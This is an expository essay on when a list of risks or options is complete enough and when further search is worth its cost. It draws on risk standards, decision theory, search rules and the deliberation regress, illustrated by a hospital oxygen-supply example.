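# Deciding When Enough Possibilities Have Been Considered: The Limits of Self-Assessed Completeness in Risk Identification

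## What it means to have considered enough possibilities

Risk identification is the part of risk management in which people work out what could go wrong, before they ask how likely or how bad it would be. Almost anyone with a decision to make starts in a similar way, by listing what the decision might depend on. A doctor lists the illnesses that would explain a fever, and a family buying a house lists what could spoil the purchase. Here, a possibility is anything a decision might need to take into account, whether an option, a hypothesis, a consequence or a way of failing. Nobody can keep listing possibilities forever, so everyone stops at some point, usually without proof that nothing important is missing.

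An agent (a person or group with a decision to make) has to decide when to stop adding to a list of possibilities, and somebody else, such as a safety inspector, may have to judge whether the list is complete. The agent can always search a little longer, whereas the inspector often has only the finished list to go on. Neither can know beforehand whether another hour of thought would be worthwhile, because that depends on what it would turn up. In practice, the people who wrote the list are usually the ones who judge that it lacks nothing important, so it matters how far this judgment, called *self-assessed completeness*, should be trusted.

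### The oxygen supply of a hospital

Suppose a hospital team is listing the ways its oxygen supply can fail. Liquid oxygen sits in a tank outdoors. A vaporiser turns it into gas, a regulator brings the gas to the right pressure, and a main pipe carries it into the building, where branch pipes, shut-off valves and wall outlets take it to the beds. If the pressure drops, a changeover valve switches to a bank of reserve cylinders, which feeds the same main pipe. The team's drawing of the system shows these nine parts.

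The team has recorded that each part could stop passing oxygen or leak, which gives 18 entries. Members added four more from experience: the delivery tanker does not arrive, a contractor closes the wrong valve, a power cut silences the pressure alarms, or a lorry hits the tank. The team has to recommend either that the hospital keep its present reserve or that it pay for a second supply with its own pipe into the building. With 22 entries listed, the chair asks whether to keep looking for more.

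### Hazards, risks and the limits of awareness

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a risk management vocabulary, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022). It defines a hazard as a "source of potential harm" and risk identification as the "process of finding, recognizing and describing risks". Identification covers the sources of risk, the events that might follow, their causes and their possible consequences. Risk analysis then determines how large each risk is, and risk evaluation compares the result with criteria of acceptability. The hospital team has so far only identified risks and has not yet asked how often the tanker fails to turn up or how many patients would suffer. The vocabulary also defines an event to include something expected that does not happen, so the missing tanker belongs on the sheet as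 much as the burst pipe does.

"Risk" has a broad and a narrow meaning. ISO's general guidelines, *Risk management* (2018), define it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes unexpected gains as well as losses. Safety engineers need the narrow meaning, which also suits a hospital better. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that Guide 51, ISO's guide for writers of safety standards, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people.

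A hazard can be large while the risk is small. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) give the example of the ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, though the risk is great in a rowboat but small in a liner. Safeguards make the difference, and they count simple awareness as one. A driver who knows about a hole in the road around the corner runs less risk than one who doesn't.

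In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson give a more exact definition of awareness. An agent is aware of a possibility if she could factor it into the decision at hand "without either further evidence gathering or reflection". The causes of unawareness range from missing concepts (nobody in 1800 could have worried about the internet) to absent-mindedness. Being unaware of a possibility differs from thinking it unlikely. A team member who puts the chance of an earthquake at one in a million is aware of earthquakes, but if nobody on the team has thought of earthquakes, the team has no estimate of their likelihood.

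In one of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, a list of outcomes can look complete to the person who made it and still leave out important possibilities. A conservationist wants to get rid of the prickly pear, a cactus that has invaded Australia. She can release a moth that may eat it, or she can go on having workers dig it up by hand. Her table of outcomes has two columns, one in which the moth eats the cactus and one in which it does not. She can give the columns probabilities that add up to one, but the table leaves out the possibility that the moth eats native plants and becomes a pest itself, as well as options such as a targeted chemical. The example is based on real events. In the 1920s the moth did wipe out the cactus, but some other imported predators did a good deal of damage, so a good outcome is poor evidence that the list of possibilities was complete.

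To answer the chair's question, the team needs a stopping rule, which determines when to end a search for further possibilities. The team could stop at five o'clock, after going through every part on the drawing, or after an hour without a new entry. How good each rule is depends on what the team wants its list to be when it stops, and describing that goal as "complete" causes problems.

### Four senses of "complete"

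Hospitals share this problem with the planners of nuclear waste repositories, who must consider safety over very long periods and have every reason to be careful about what they leave out. Yet *Scenario Analysis for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Waste Repositories* (Tosoni, Salo and Zio, 2018), a review of their methods, reported that the field had no consensus on what it means for a set of scenarios to be comprehensive. The term has at least four meanings worth distinguishing.

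No list of possibilities is complete in the sense the word seems to promise, with nothing omitted. This point came up early in the nuclear industry. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, a pioneering attempt to calculate the risk of accidents at American nuclear power plants. The study used event trees, which trace what could follow from an initial failure, and fault trees, which work back from a failure to the combinations of causes that could produce it. In an outside review for the commission, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method but judged it "conceptually impossible" for such trees to be complete in a mathematical sense.

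A list can fall short of this standard by lacking detail or by leaving out possibilities altogether, and only the second is a concern. Each entry stands for a family of cases. "Pipe break", as Kaplan and Garrick point out, covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each with slightly different damage. The hospital team could split its 22 entries into 200 by naming every joint and every size of crack, but the list would cover nothing new. Steele and Stefánsson call such splitting *refinement*, and they call adding something outside all the old entries *expansion*. The length of a list is therefore a bad guide to its completeness. A single entry that reads "the patients get no oxygen" covers a great deal but is too broad to be useful.

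A list is **complete relative to a model** if it covers every case that a chosen description of the system can generate. The team can show this by counting. Nine parts with two ways of failing each make 18 combinations, and all 18 are on the sheet. But a driver could fill the tank with the wrong gas. No part has stopped and nothing leaks, so the pressure stays normal and the alarms stay silent while the patients breathe something other than oxygen. Or an epidemic could fill the wards, and the beds could draw gas faster than the vaporiser can make it, so that the pressure falls although the tank is full. Neither case is among the 18 combinations. The team's proof is sound, but it applies only to the system as drawn, and the drawing doesn't show what the gas is or how much of it the wards use.

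**Complete enough for a decision.** A list is complete in this sense if it omits nothing that would change what should be done. This is a much weaker requirement than the first, and a list with enormous gaps can meet it. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, some people thought imported coal was a viable alternative. Steele and Stefánsson observe that the decision-makers did not have climate change in mind, though it was one of the best reasons to choose hydropower. Had they known about it, they would have made the same choice with more conviction.

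The same could be true of the hospital's list. If the entries already show that too much depends on one main pipe, the team can overlook a dozen further ways of breaking that pipe, because they would only strengthen the case for a second supply. But the team should not overlook the possibility of a tank being filled with the wrong gas. If the same company fills both tanks, the second supply may contain the wrong gas too, and the hospital might do better to spend the money on an instrument that tests the gas in the pipe. A list that is complete enough for one decision is also not necessarily complete enough for another. The 22 entries might be enough to settle whether to buy a second supply and still be a poor basis for the emergency instructions on the ward wall.

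Lewis and colleagues wrote, similarly, that what matters is to show with reasonable assurance "that only small contributions are omitted". This test can give a different answer from asking whether the omissions would change the decision, since a small contribution may tip a close choice and a large one may not change a lopsided choice. Both tests require some knowledge of what was omitted, so examining the list alone cannot establish the kind of completeness that decision-makers mostly care about.

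**Covering what was reasonably foreseeable.** The test in negligence law is what a reasonable person in the same position would have anticipated, and safety standards use similar language. Guide 51, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, requires the identification of hazards together with "reasonably foreseeable hazardous situations and events". This standard measures a list against what its makers could have known, which makes it fairer to them than the other three but less useful to the people the list was supposed to protect. Early industrialists could not have foreseen a planet-wide greenhouse effect, so they might easily pass this test, but passing it would not reduce the warming.

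A list can also omit a foreseeable possibility and still be sufficient for a decision. Suppose that other hospitals have often reported a fault in one make of wall outlet, and that the team never looked at their reports. The team has missed something foreseeable, but if the fault has no bearing on whether to buy a second supply, the list may still be good enough for that recommendation. How inspectors and courts decide what a team ought to have foreseen is a separate and contested question.

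### Adding "something else"

The team can easily make any list exhaustive by adding a *catch-all*, an entry that covers every possibility the list does not name. If the team writes "something else" as the twenty-third entry, every possible failure of the oxygen supply falls under some entry.

A critic of the Reactor Safety Study complained, in Kaplan and Garrick's paraphrase, that the list of possible accidents is infinite while any analysis is finite, and that the frightening accidents are the ones the analysts have not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick define a risk as a set of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its probability and its consequence. In answer to the critic, they propose adding a triplet for the category "other", which makes the set "logically complete". They admit that this looks like a trick, but defend it as slightly more than one because it replaces the worry about unlisted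 accidents with the quantitative question of what probability to give the new category. There is always some evidence about that probability, because nothing in the category has happened yet, or it would have had its own entry.

They have a point about the probability, since the hospital can learn something from years of trouble-free running about how often unlisted failures occur. The third member of the triplet, the consequence, is harder to fill in because nobody can know what would follow from a scenario that nobody has described. It might be a flickering gauge or forty deaths. The catch-all also gives the staff nothing to inspect, repair or rehearse. At most it supports a general precaution, such as a portable cylinder at every bed, that would help whatever the cause. This logical kind of completeness is worth little, since a list with two entries, "the tank runs empty" and "something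 else", is exactly as exhaustive as the team's 23.

The entry may not even have a clear meaning. "Any number but six" makes sense for a die because everyone knows the other five faces, but Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can form the idea of *all* the remaining ways the world might be. She would need a complete set of possibilities from which to subtract the ones she has thought of. Only some formal models of unawareness include a catch-all.

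Kaplan and Garrick also reply to the critic that incompleteness is no argument against building reactors, since an analysis of any alternative would be incomplete too. People still use this argument. Both analyses would indeed be incomplete, but perhaps to very different degrees. People have had more opportunity to discover unexpected failures in a technology with a century of accidents behind it than in one that nobody has yet built.

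### Why an omission differs from an ordinary error

A critic can dispute a wrong number. If the sheet lists the tanker as failing to arrive once in fifty years, a pharmacist who remembers two missed deliveries last winter will object, and the delivery log can be checked to settle the matter. Critics could challenge the Reactor Safety Study in the same way because it had taken a position, concluding that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by human action added almost nothing to the total risk. Lewis and colleagues read other experts' objections and were not convinced that this conclusion was correct.

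When people leave a possibility off a list of risks, they make no claim about it. Kaplan and Garrick mention a case in Los Angeles in which some people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. If someone had asked him beforehand whether it was risky to reach inside, he would have said no. The possibility of a snake had not occurred to him, so more skill with probabilities would not have saved him, and checking his reasoning would not have revealed a faulty step.

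The later stages of risk assessment do little to repair this, because they cover only the hazards already identified. The team will estimate 22 probabilities and propose remedies for the worst risks, but any total it then calculates for the remaining risk will omit the wrong gas. ISO's vocabulary defines residual risk as the risk left over after treatment, and a note to the definition says it "can contain unidentified risk". Missing hazards make the total too low, but it can also be too high if the list omits possible remedies. Lewis and colleagues criticised the Reactor Safety Study because it could not quantify how well people adapt during an accident, as the staff of the Browns Ferry plant had done. Since the study's list of accidents also had gaps, they could not say whether its probability of a core melt was too high or too low.

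Rereading the sheet doesn't solve the problem either, because it reminds the reader only of what is already listed. Recording how the search was done, as well as what it found, can help. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that a risk register, an organisation's record of its identified risks, also state the scope, assumptions and methods behind them. If the hospital's sheet says at the top "nine parts, each blocked or leaking", a reader who has never seen the building can at least ask what happens when the pipes are sound but carry the wrong gas.

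## When further consideration is worth its cost

Economists and decision theorists would tell the chair of the hospital team that the team should keep searching for as long as it expects another round to improve the decision by more than the round will cost. The expected improvement minus the cost is the *value of further consideration*. Estimating this value is harder than stating the rule.

### A break-even chance of 2%

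Suppose that another day of the team's time costs £2,000. Most days would add nothing that matters, but on a lucky day the team would make a decisive find, meaning a hazard or a remedy that changes its recommendation and so saves the hospital £100,000. If the chance of such a find is p, the day is worth, in pounds and on average,

100,000p − 2,000

An extra day breaks even when p is 2%, so the team should continue only if p is higher. At 5% the day gains £3,000 on average, and at 1% it loses £1,000.

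Finding another hazard is useful only if it changes the recommendation, so identifying one more way the main pipe could break may be worth nothing here. The £100,000 also has to allow for the chance that the hazard would never have occurred. If the present supply is unsafe, each further day of discussion also puts patients at risk, which adds to the cost of wages. If the team values that risk at £1,000 a day, the break-even chance rises to 3%.

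The finance office can price a day's work, and an engineer can estimate what a wrong recommendation would cost. But nobody has measured the chance that the day's work will produce a decisive find, and estimating it also takes time. One member may put it at 1% and another at 5%, which leads them to opposite advice, and they can't settle the disagreement by checking a delivery log. Estimating is even harder when the stakes are higher. If a find would save £10 million, the break-even chance is 0.02%, and the team would have to distinguish one chance in 10,000 from one in 1,000 by intuition.

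*The zetetic turn and the procedural turn*, a philosophy paper on the rationality of inquiry, defends the weak principle that using up something valuable, such as time or attention, is a reason against pursuing an inquiry. A cautious team that would prefer to search until it runs out of ideas therefore has a reason to stop earlier. In one of the paper's examples, Gertrude, the head of security at a shop, has seventeen hours of video and wants to know whether a customer has been stealing. After one hour she has extremely convincing evidence of theft, but she watches the other sixteen anyway. Although her belief is well supported, she has wasted those sixteen hours.

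In an opposite example, Loeb is mildly curious whether Mainz has more inhabitants than Lübeck. The first two dozen facts he thinks of all favour Mainz, so he stops, although the rest of what he knows points the other way. It is reasonable for him to stop, even though his total evidence doesn't support his conclusion. People should therefore judge a search separately from its result. If an unlisted hazard cuts off the oxygen next year, that alone will not prove that the team stopped too soon.

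Gertrude had one advantage over the hospital team, which is that she knew how much film there was.

### Searching among known places

The best-known rule for stopping a search comes from *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979). A searcher, Pandora, has several closed boxes, each containing a prize. She knows the probability of every possible prize size in each box, but she must pay a fee to open a box and see what it holds. She opens boxes one at a time, stops when she likes, and keeps only the best prize she has found.

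Weitzman gives each box a *reservation value*, z (he calls it a reservation price). This is the size of prize that Pandora would need to have in hand already to be indifferent between opening the box and leaving it shut. If prizes arrive without delay, z solves

c = E[max(X − z, 0)]

where c is the fee, X is the unknown prize and E takes the average over everything the box might contain. The right-hand side is the average amount by which the box will beat z, counting zero when it fails to. Pandora should open the box with the highest z first, and stop once her best prize exceeds the z of every box still closed.

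Suppose the hospital team could spend £2,000 investigating a supplier who has a 10% chance of offering a remedy that saves £100,000. Then, in thousands of pounds, 2 = 0.1 × (100 − z), so z = 80. If the team already has a remedy that saves £50,000, a 10% chance of saving another £50,000 is worth £5,000, which is more than the investigation costs. If its existing remedy saves £90,000, the investigation is worth only £1,000 and the team should stop. With a 2% chance of success, z falls to zero, which matches the earlier break-even point for a team with no remedy.

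Under this rule, the best option to explore first can be one that is worth less on its own. Weitzman imagines a research department with two technologies to develop, of which it will use only one. Alpha costs 15 and takes one period, and it saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and takes two periods, and it has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. With interest at 10% per period, alpha on its own is worth 55.5 and omega only 19.7. Yet the department should develop omega first, because a success would end the search, while after a failure it can still turn to alpha. The reservation values are about 58 for omega and 56 for alpha. Starting with omega raises the expected value only slightly, from 55.9 to 56.3, but anyone planning a search can use the principle that unlikely places with large prizes deserve an early look.

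However, Pandora knows how many boxes she has and what each might contain. The hospital team could list its sources in the same way, including the tanker driver, other hospitals' incident reports and the drawings from the last building extension, and guess the odds for each. But it can't give a reservation value to a source that nobody has thought of consulting. Pandora's boxes are also independent, so opening one doesn't help her predict what is in the others, whereas sources of information about hazards are usually related. If the driver mentions that the same hose fits two kinds of tank, the supplier's delivery records become much more worth checking.

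Weitzman says he left out correlated prizes and newly arising opportunities, among other features, and he warns that the rule's success depends on his simplifications "more crucially than might be supposed". He still hoped it would serve as a rough guide to which project to try first. The team can use it that way to rank its known sources, but not to show that those sources are enough.

### Looking one step ahead

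Opening one of Weitzman's boxes reveals everything inside, but a day of thought may be useless unless a second day follows. Computer scientists ran into this problem with game-playing programs, which must decide how long to examine possible moves before making one. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, proposed treating each step of the search as a decision, like a move on the board. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, define the *value of computation* as the expected improvement in the decision from performing one computation and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of all the computations involved.

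To work out exactly whether another computation is worthwhile, an agent would have to plan the entire rest of the search. Russell and Wefald approximate this by valuing each computation as though it were the last. The agent then needs only the expected value of its best choice after the computation, the value of its best choice now, and the value lost by doing the computation.

The hospital example shows how this approximation fails. Suppose the team would spend the first day reading the supplier's delivery records and the second comparing any odd entries with the hospital's own pressure readings. The records alone could never change the recommendation, so the first day, valued as if it were the last, costs £2,000 and gains nothing, and the team stops. But suppose there is a 20% chance that the records contain something odd, and that in half of those cases the comparison leads to a decisive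 find. The team would spend £2,000 on the first day and have a 20% chance of spending another £2,000 on the second, for an average of £2,400. It would have a 10% chance of saving £100,000, so the two-day plan is worth £7,600 on average.

Callaway and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an emergency manager uses simulations to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. A single simulation may not make her confident enough to decide against evacuating a city, but two or more could. The one-step rule is optimal when each computation improves the decision by less than the one before, but otherwise it leads to too little thought.

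How much this matters depends on how much time and effort thinking takes. Callaway and colleagues had a program predict which of two outcomes would occur, gaining 1 if it was right and losing 1 if it was wrong. Before answering, it could buy up to 29 noisy hints. The researchers compared the one-step rule with a learned rule that also used the value of perfect information, which is what the program would gain from knowing the truth. Wherever it was best to buy more than one hint, the learned rule scored between 7% and 36% higher. When hints cost 0.1 or more, the one-step value was enough to predict the true value of another hint, but when hints cost 0.001, the value of perfect information carried more weight. Teams looking for hazards are usually closer to the second situation, because a day of their time costs much less than an accident.

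Looking further ahead to fix this has problems too. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) reports experiments in which a longer horizon led to poor performance because each prediction about future thinking relied on other approximate predictions, and the errors accumulated.

The one-step rule can err only by stopping too early. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) prove in *Selecting Computations* that whenever the rule favours another computation, the best possible policy does too. A team that expects the next day of searching to be worthwhile on its own can therefore continue without planning beyond that day. If the next day would not be worthwhile on its own, that is a sufficient reason to stop only if the same would be true in every situation the search could still lead to.

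Hay and colleagues also prove that the best policy performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. If the team thinks there is a 10% chance that it has missed a decisive hazard, knowing for certain would be worth £10,000, so at £2,000 a day the best search lasts no more than five days on average. An individual search can run longer. In one of their examples, successes and failures in a series of trials cancel each other out, and it can be optimal to continue for as long as the evidence stays balanced, however many trials that takes.

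Despite its flaws, the single-step assumption worked well in practice for Russell and Wefald. Their Othello program soundly beat one that used a standard search method, while examining significantly fewer positions. But an Othello program can generate every legal move from the rules of the game, while the hospital team has no rules for generating all the ways an oxygen supply can fail.

### "Good enough" for options and for hazards

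In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon proposed a stopping rule that needs no probabilities. An agent sets an aspiration level, the lowest result that counts as satisfactory, and takes the first option that reaches it. Simon later called this *satisficing*. The hospital might decide that a second supply must last for 24 hours and cost less than £300,000, and then buy the first one that meets both conditions.

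In Simon's account, the aspiration level comes from the agent's experience of the search. It rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. A family selling a house will hold out for more if they get three offers in the first week, and will settle for less after a month without any. But some levels come from outside the search. Patients who need 24 hours of reserve oxygen still need it even if every supplier's tank is too small.

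Satisficing resembles Weitzman's rule when all of Pandora's boxes are alike. The boxes then share one reservation value, and her best policy is to open them until a prize exceeds it. She behaves like a satisficer, except that she calculates her aspiration level from known probabilities, while Simon's agent learns it during the search. The calculated level usually does better when the probabilities are known. The chair doesn't know them, and a simple rule of thumb can perform very well in such conditions.

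This works for options because the hospital will buy only one second supply. Once it finds a satisfactory one, it can inspect and test it, and by missing better ones it loses only the difference in quality or price. It doesn't work for hazards, because patients face all of them at once, including those nobody has listed. Listing a burst pipe as a hazard does not reduce the danger from the wrong gas.

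Weitzman's rule has the same limitation. It ignores how bad a box's worst contents are because Pandora can leave a poor prize in its box, whereas a hospital can't decline a hazard. *A more general Pandora's rule?* (2015) points out that the model also excludes problems in which the agent's payoff depends on all the prizes she uncovers, not just the one she takes. Losses from hazards depend on the unopened boxes too.

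It is also unclear what an aspiration level for hazards would measure. If the team aims for 30 entries, it can get there by splitting the ones it has. If it aims for an acceptably low remaining risk, it can't tell whether it has succeeded, because that risk includes hazards it hasn't listed. Lowering the level when new hazards become hard to find is also risky. A family that gets no offers on its house learns something about house prices, but a team may stop thinking of hazards because it is tired, even when more remain.

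### The agent who expects a better idea

Standard decision theory takes a set of options as given, and a rational agent chooses the one with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The philosopher Igor Douven challenged this starting point in *Decision Theory and the Rationality of Further Deliberation* (2002). He considers an agent who has identified the best of her options but expects that she would come up with a better one if she thought for longer. The standard theory offers no ground for criticising her choice. Yet if she has plenty of time and would lose little by thinking longer, acting now seems irrational by her own standards.

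Suppose the team has calculated that the second supply is better than the present reserve. An engineer then says that with another day she would have a 60% chance of designing a version that is £30,000 cheaper. If the team compares only the two existing options, it will recommend the second supply this afternoon. That comparison leaves out the expected gain from waiting, which is 0.6 × £30,000 minus the day's £2,000 cost, or £16,000.

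A defender of the standard theory can reply that the team left out an option, "think for another day and then choose". If the team adds it to the sheet, it has the highest expected utility, and the hasty recommendation is wrong by the theory's own standard. Russell and Wefald in effect make the same move when they treat search steps as decisions. This is a good reply, so Douven's case doesn't refute the principle of maximising expected utility. The case does show that the principle yields a verdict only relative to a list of options, and that it contains no requirement about what the list must include. Simon had made the related observation in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* that any model of rational behaviour includes assumptions about what the agent controls and what she must take as fixed.

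Even with the extra option, the agent has to estimate the value of thinking further before she knows what she will think of, which is hard when she can't describe the possibilities at all. A vague feeling that something better must exist is not enough, because almost everyone has that feeling about almost every decision, and a person who always acted on it would never stop deliberating. The engineer's estimate is useful because it includes a size and a probability that the team can weigh against the £2,000.

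The argument also does not rule out complacency. It applies only to an agent who stops although she expects to do better by continuing. A team that is sure it has thought of everything expects to gain nothing from another day of work, so the argument doesn't apply to it, even if its list of risks is terrible.

### Precautions in place of further search

The gain from a decisive find has so far been £100,000, but the hospital can reduce it by making its decision less vulnerable to whatever it has overlooked. A smaller gain gives the hospital less reason to keep looking.

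Further searching is worth less when the hospital can undo its choice. Suppose it leases the second supply for a year instead of buying it, and ending the lease would recover £60,000 of the £100,000 loss if the choice proved to be a mistake. Finding the problem now would then save only £40,000, so another day of searching would need a 5% chance of finding it to break even, up from 2%.

Monitoring has a similar effect. An instrument that tests the gas in the pipe will detect the wrong gas whatever the cause, be it a bad delivery, a swapped hose or something nobody has imagined. If the instrument prevented three quarters of the loss from unlisted hazards, £25,000 would remain at stake and the break-even chance would be 8%. Safety margins also help. A three-day reserve will cover any two-day interruption, including one whose cause never appeared on the sheet.

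These precautions also cost money, so the team has to compare them with more searching. Suppose the instrument costs £6,000, the same as three days' work, and there is a 10% chance of an unlisted hazard that would cost £100,000. The expected loss is £10,000. The instrument removes £7,500 of it, for a net gain of £1,500, while three days of searching with a 2% chance of success each day would break even. If the daily chance were 3%, the three days would gain £3,000 and be the better purchase. This comparison, too, depends on the daily chance of success, which nobody has measured.

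A precaution can also make a longer search more attractive by reducing the losses from waiting. Weitzman mentions that it may be best to begin with a cheap, low-risk project that brings modest benefits while the search for the best alternative continues, even if the searcher is unlikely to choose that project in the end. The hospital could put a portable cylinder beside every bed this week, so that patients face less risk while the team thinks for another few days.

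Whether a precaution can replace further consideration depends on what the team has missed. The instrument is no help in a fire, and ending a lease cannot undo a patient's death. Reversibility is especially easy to overestimate, because an agent may be able to stop an activity but not undo its effects. The conservationist in Steele and Stefánsson's example can stop the diggers at any time, but she can't recover the moths once she has released them. She therefore has more reason to investigate what else the moths might eat before releasing them than to investigate the diggers.

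## The regress of deciding how long to decide

The hospital team should search for another day if the chance of a decisive find is above 2%, but one member puts the chance at 1% and another at 5%. The chair could call an hour-long meeting to settle the disagreement, but that hour costs money too. Someone could fairly ask for a few minutes to discuss whether to hold the meeting, and someone else could ask whether those few minutes are worth it.

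Philosophers call this the regress problem. Lin's *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* (2014) gives "Have I worked out enough alternatives to choose from?" as one of the questions that start it. In daily life people do stop at some point, and the difficulty is explaining why it is rational to stop there.

### A meeting about a meeting

The argument has three premises:

1. A choice is rational only if the agent reached it by a procedure that she rationally chose.
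2. Choosing a procedure is itself a decision, which needs a further procedure.
3. Every decision costs time or effort, and the agent has a limited amount of both.

If all three premises are true, the team can't rationally recommend a second supply until it has rationally chosen how long to deliberate, and before that it must rationally choose how to make that choice, and so on forever. Since each step takes some time or effort, the team either never decides about the oxygen or stops at a level it has not justified. If it stops, then by premise 1, stopping there is irrational, and so is every choice that depends on it.

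One reply to the regress is that the stakes soon become too small to matter. Suppose the team works an eight-hour day, an hour costs £250, and the team treats 1% and 5% as equally likely. The average is 3%, which makes another day of searching worth £1,000 after its cost. If an hour's meeting could reveal the true figure, the team would search at 5%, gaining £3,000, and stop at 1%, gaining nothing. The average gain would be £1,500, so the meeting would add £500 at a cost of £250. If the meeting had only a 40% chance of settling the matter, it would add £200, which is less than it costs. A preliminary discussion that revealed for certain whether the meeting would settle the matter would be worth at most £125, the cost of half an hour, whatever the meeting's chance of success.

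This is comforting in practice, but it doesn't refute the argument. The team reached the figure of £125 by more deliberation, which it had not justified either. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) objects to reasoning about the costs of reasoning because each new level adds its own costs and usually poses a harder problem than the level below. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* proves that three such problems are computationally hard, so planning a search well can take more work than the search itself. In one of the three, an agent has to divide a limited budget for gathering information among the actions she is choosing between.

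Someone could deny premise 3 and treat thinking as free, as standard expected utility theory does. Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, complained that it would require a person who had to bet on a remote digit of π to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize (quoted in Lipman 1991, *How to Decide How to Decide How to*). Treating thinking as free would end the regress, but it would also leave out the limits that gave the team its problem.

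*Defeasible Decisions* (2013), which calls the regress "Hamlet's problem", rejects premise 1 instead. It accepts that the highest level of reasoning will not be optimal, and doubts that "optimal" means much when an analysis can always be extended. If the team will revise its analysis a minute from now, it matters less whether the present version is the best possible. The paper also describes a related problem, "turning stones", in which an agent can't tell what is relevant without first looking at irrelevant things. It advises never starting to sort the relevant from the irrelevant. Most irrelevant matters don't come up, and many relevant ones are also left out, because somebody finds a good argument for acting now and time runs out.

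On this view, the chair can skip the meeting about how long to meet and call a vote as soon as someone has made a good case for acting. But leaving out relevant matters is a large concession in a hazard search, because the wrong gas could be one of them. The team also can't count on revising its analysis once the hospital has paid for the second supply.

### Putting every level into one set of options

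Lipman worked on the regress because it threatened a common practice in economics. Economists often explain imperfect choices by saying that better ones would have taken too much thought, and then assume that the agent has chosen the best way of deciding, given how much thought each way takes. This looks inconsistent, because an agent who can't choose the best action may not be able to choose the best procedure either.

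In Lipman's main example, an agent can take either $100 or a second sum, which is nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. She has the number in front of her, so in one sense she has all the information, but she doesn't know whether it is prime. Lipman represents her as uncertain between two states of the world, even though one of them is logically impossible, and he treats computation as ruling out states.

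He then builds up her options in steps:

- He starts with the set of actions, D₀, and her uncertainty about how good each one is, S₀. Here D₀ holds the two sums of money.
- He adds every procedure for reducing that uncertainty, such as testing the number on a calculator and then choosing. The enlarged set, D₁, still contains the original actions, as procedures that involve no computing.
- The new options bring new uncertainty, S₁. She may not know how long the test takes or whether her calculator can handle it.
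- D₂ adds ways to reduce that uncertainty too, such as buying a book of algorithms. The book raises questions of its own, which lead to D₃, and so on.

The sequence is still incomplete once every numbered level is in place. A procedure could run indefinitely, with a first computation about S₀, a second about S₁, a third about S₂ and so on. It draws on every level, so it doesn't belong to any one of them, but it becomes available when they are all combined. Lipman therefore continues the sequence transfinitely, adding a level after all the finite ones, then another after that, and numbering them as mathematicians do when they count past infinity.

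He proves that the expansion eventually ends. A procedure branches according to the results of its computations, and the number of possible results limits how many branches it can have. Lipman also limits how many aspects of her uncertainty a single computation can reveal. Both limits may be infinite, but the transfinite numbers contain levels so high that no procedure within those limits could need all the levels below. At such a level, any procedure that looks new has already appeared lower down. Lipman has then reached a *fixed point*, where the options include every way of reducing the agent's uncertainty and the uncertainty covers every option. (An ordinary infinite sequence is enough if computations have finitely many possible results, each uses finitely many aspects of the uncertainty, and every procedure has to stop.)

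At the fixed point, choosing a procedure no longer requires a decision one level up, because ways of choosing procedures are already among the options. Lipman therefore rejects premise 2. He assumes that the agent takes whichever option she perceives as best, since nothing else could explain why she chose it. This makes the economists' practice consistent, provided they describe her perceptions correctly. She does not have to work through the levels herself, because the economist constructs the sequence when building the model.

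The chair can't use Lipman's theorem to decide when to stop, because the theorem takes an agent's perceptions of what is best as given. Suppose one team thinks its list is excellent and stops the same afternoon, while another distrusts its list and keeps meeting for months. Each does what it perceives as best, so Lipman's model can describe both as choosing optimally, though he says such perceptions may be seriously flawed. The theorem also proves that a suitable set of options exists without showing how to construct it. Lipman notes that no procedure can resolve the uncertainty about itself, so even an agent with all these options can't remove all her doubts.

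Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, distinguishes between optimisation as a principle for agents to follow and as one for theorists to use in their models. Lipman defends only the second. Mongin argues that the regress damages both, and that optimising is irrational in some circumstances, though he admits that his conclusions depend on his assumptions. According to Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, Mongin finds that a solution exists only if the agent's procedure leads to the same action whatever the facts are. A team with such a procedure would hardly be deliberating rationally, since it would recommend the second supply no matter what it learned.

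### When another step is not obviously better

Lin's solution is closer to something the chair could use. On his account, deliberation has to end after finitely many steps, and the agent is justified in stopping once further deliberation about how to decide is no longer obviously better than taking one of the available actions. Premise 1 is therefore too strong, because the agent doesn't need to prove, by a procedure she has also justified, that this is the best moment to stop.

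By this standard, the chair can skip the meeting about the meeting, because it isn't obviously better than getting on with the decision. The hour would gain £250 if it were certain to settle the disagreement and lose £50 if it had a 40% chance, and nobody knows which figure is nearer the truth. The standard can also require further inquiry. If the tanker driver is standing in the corridor and could say in one minute whether his hose fits other tanks, asking him is obviously better than guessing.

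But the standard lets the team stop too easily if "obviously" means obvious to the people in the room. Another day of searching was worth £1,000 on average, but only because the team gave equal weight to two guesses. The extra day isn't obviously worthwhile to the member who said 1%, and a team that is proud of its list will hardly ever think more searching is obviously worthwhile. Douven's argument for further deliberation had the same gap. If "obviously" means obvious to a well-informed outsider, complacent teams can't stop so easily, but a team can't always tell whether it has met the standard.

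### Judging the action and the deliberation separately

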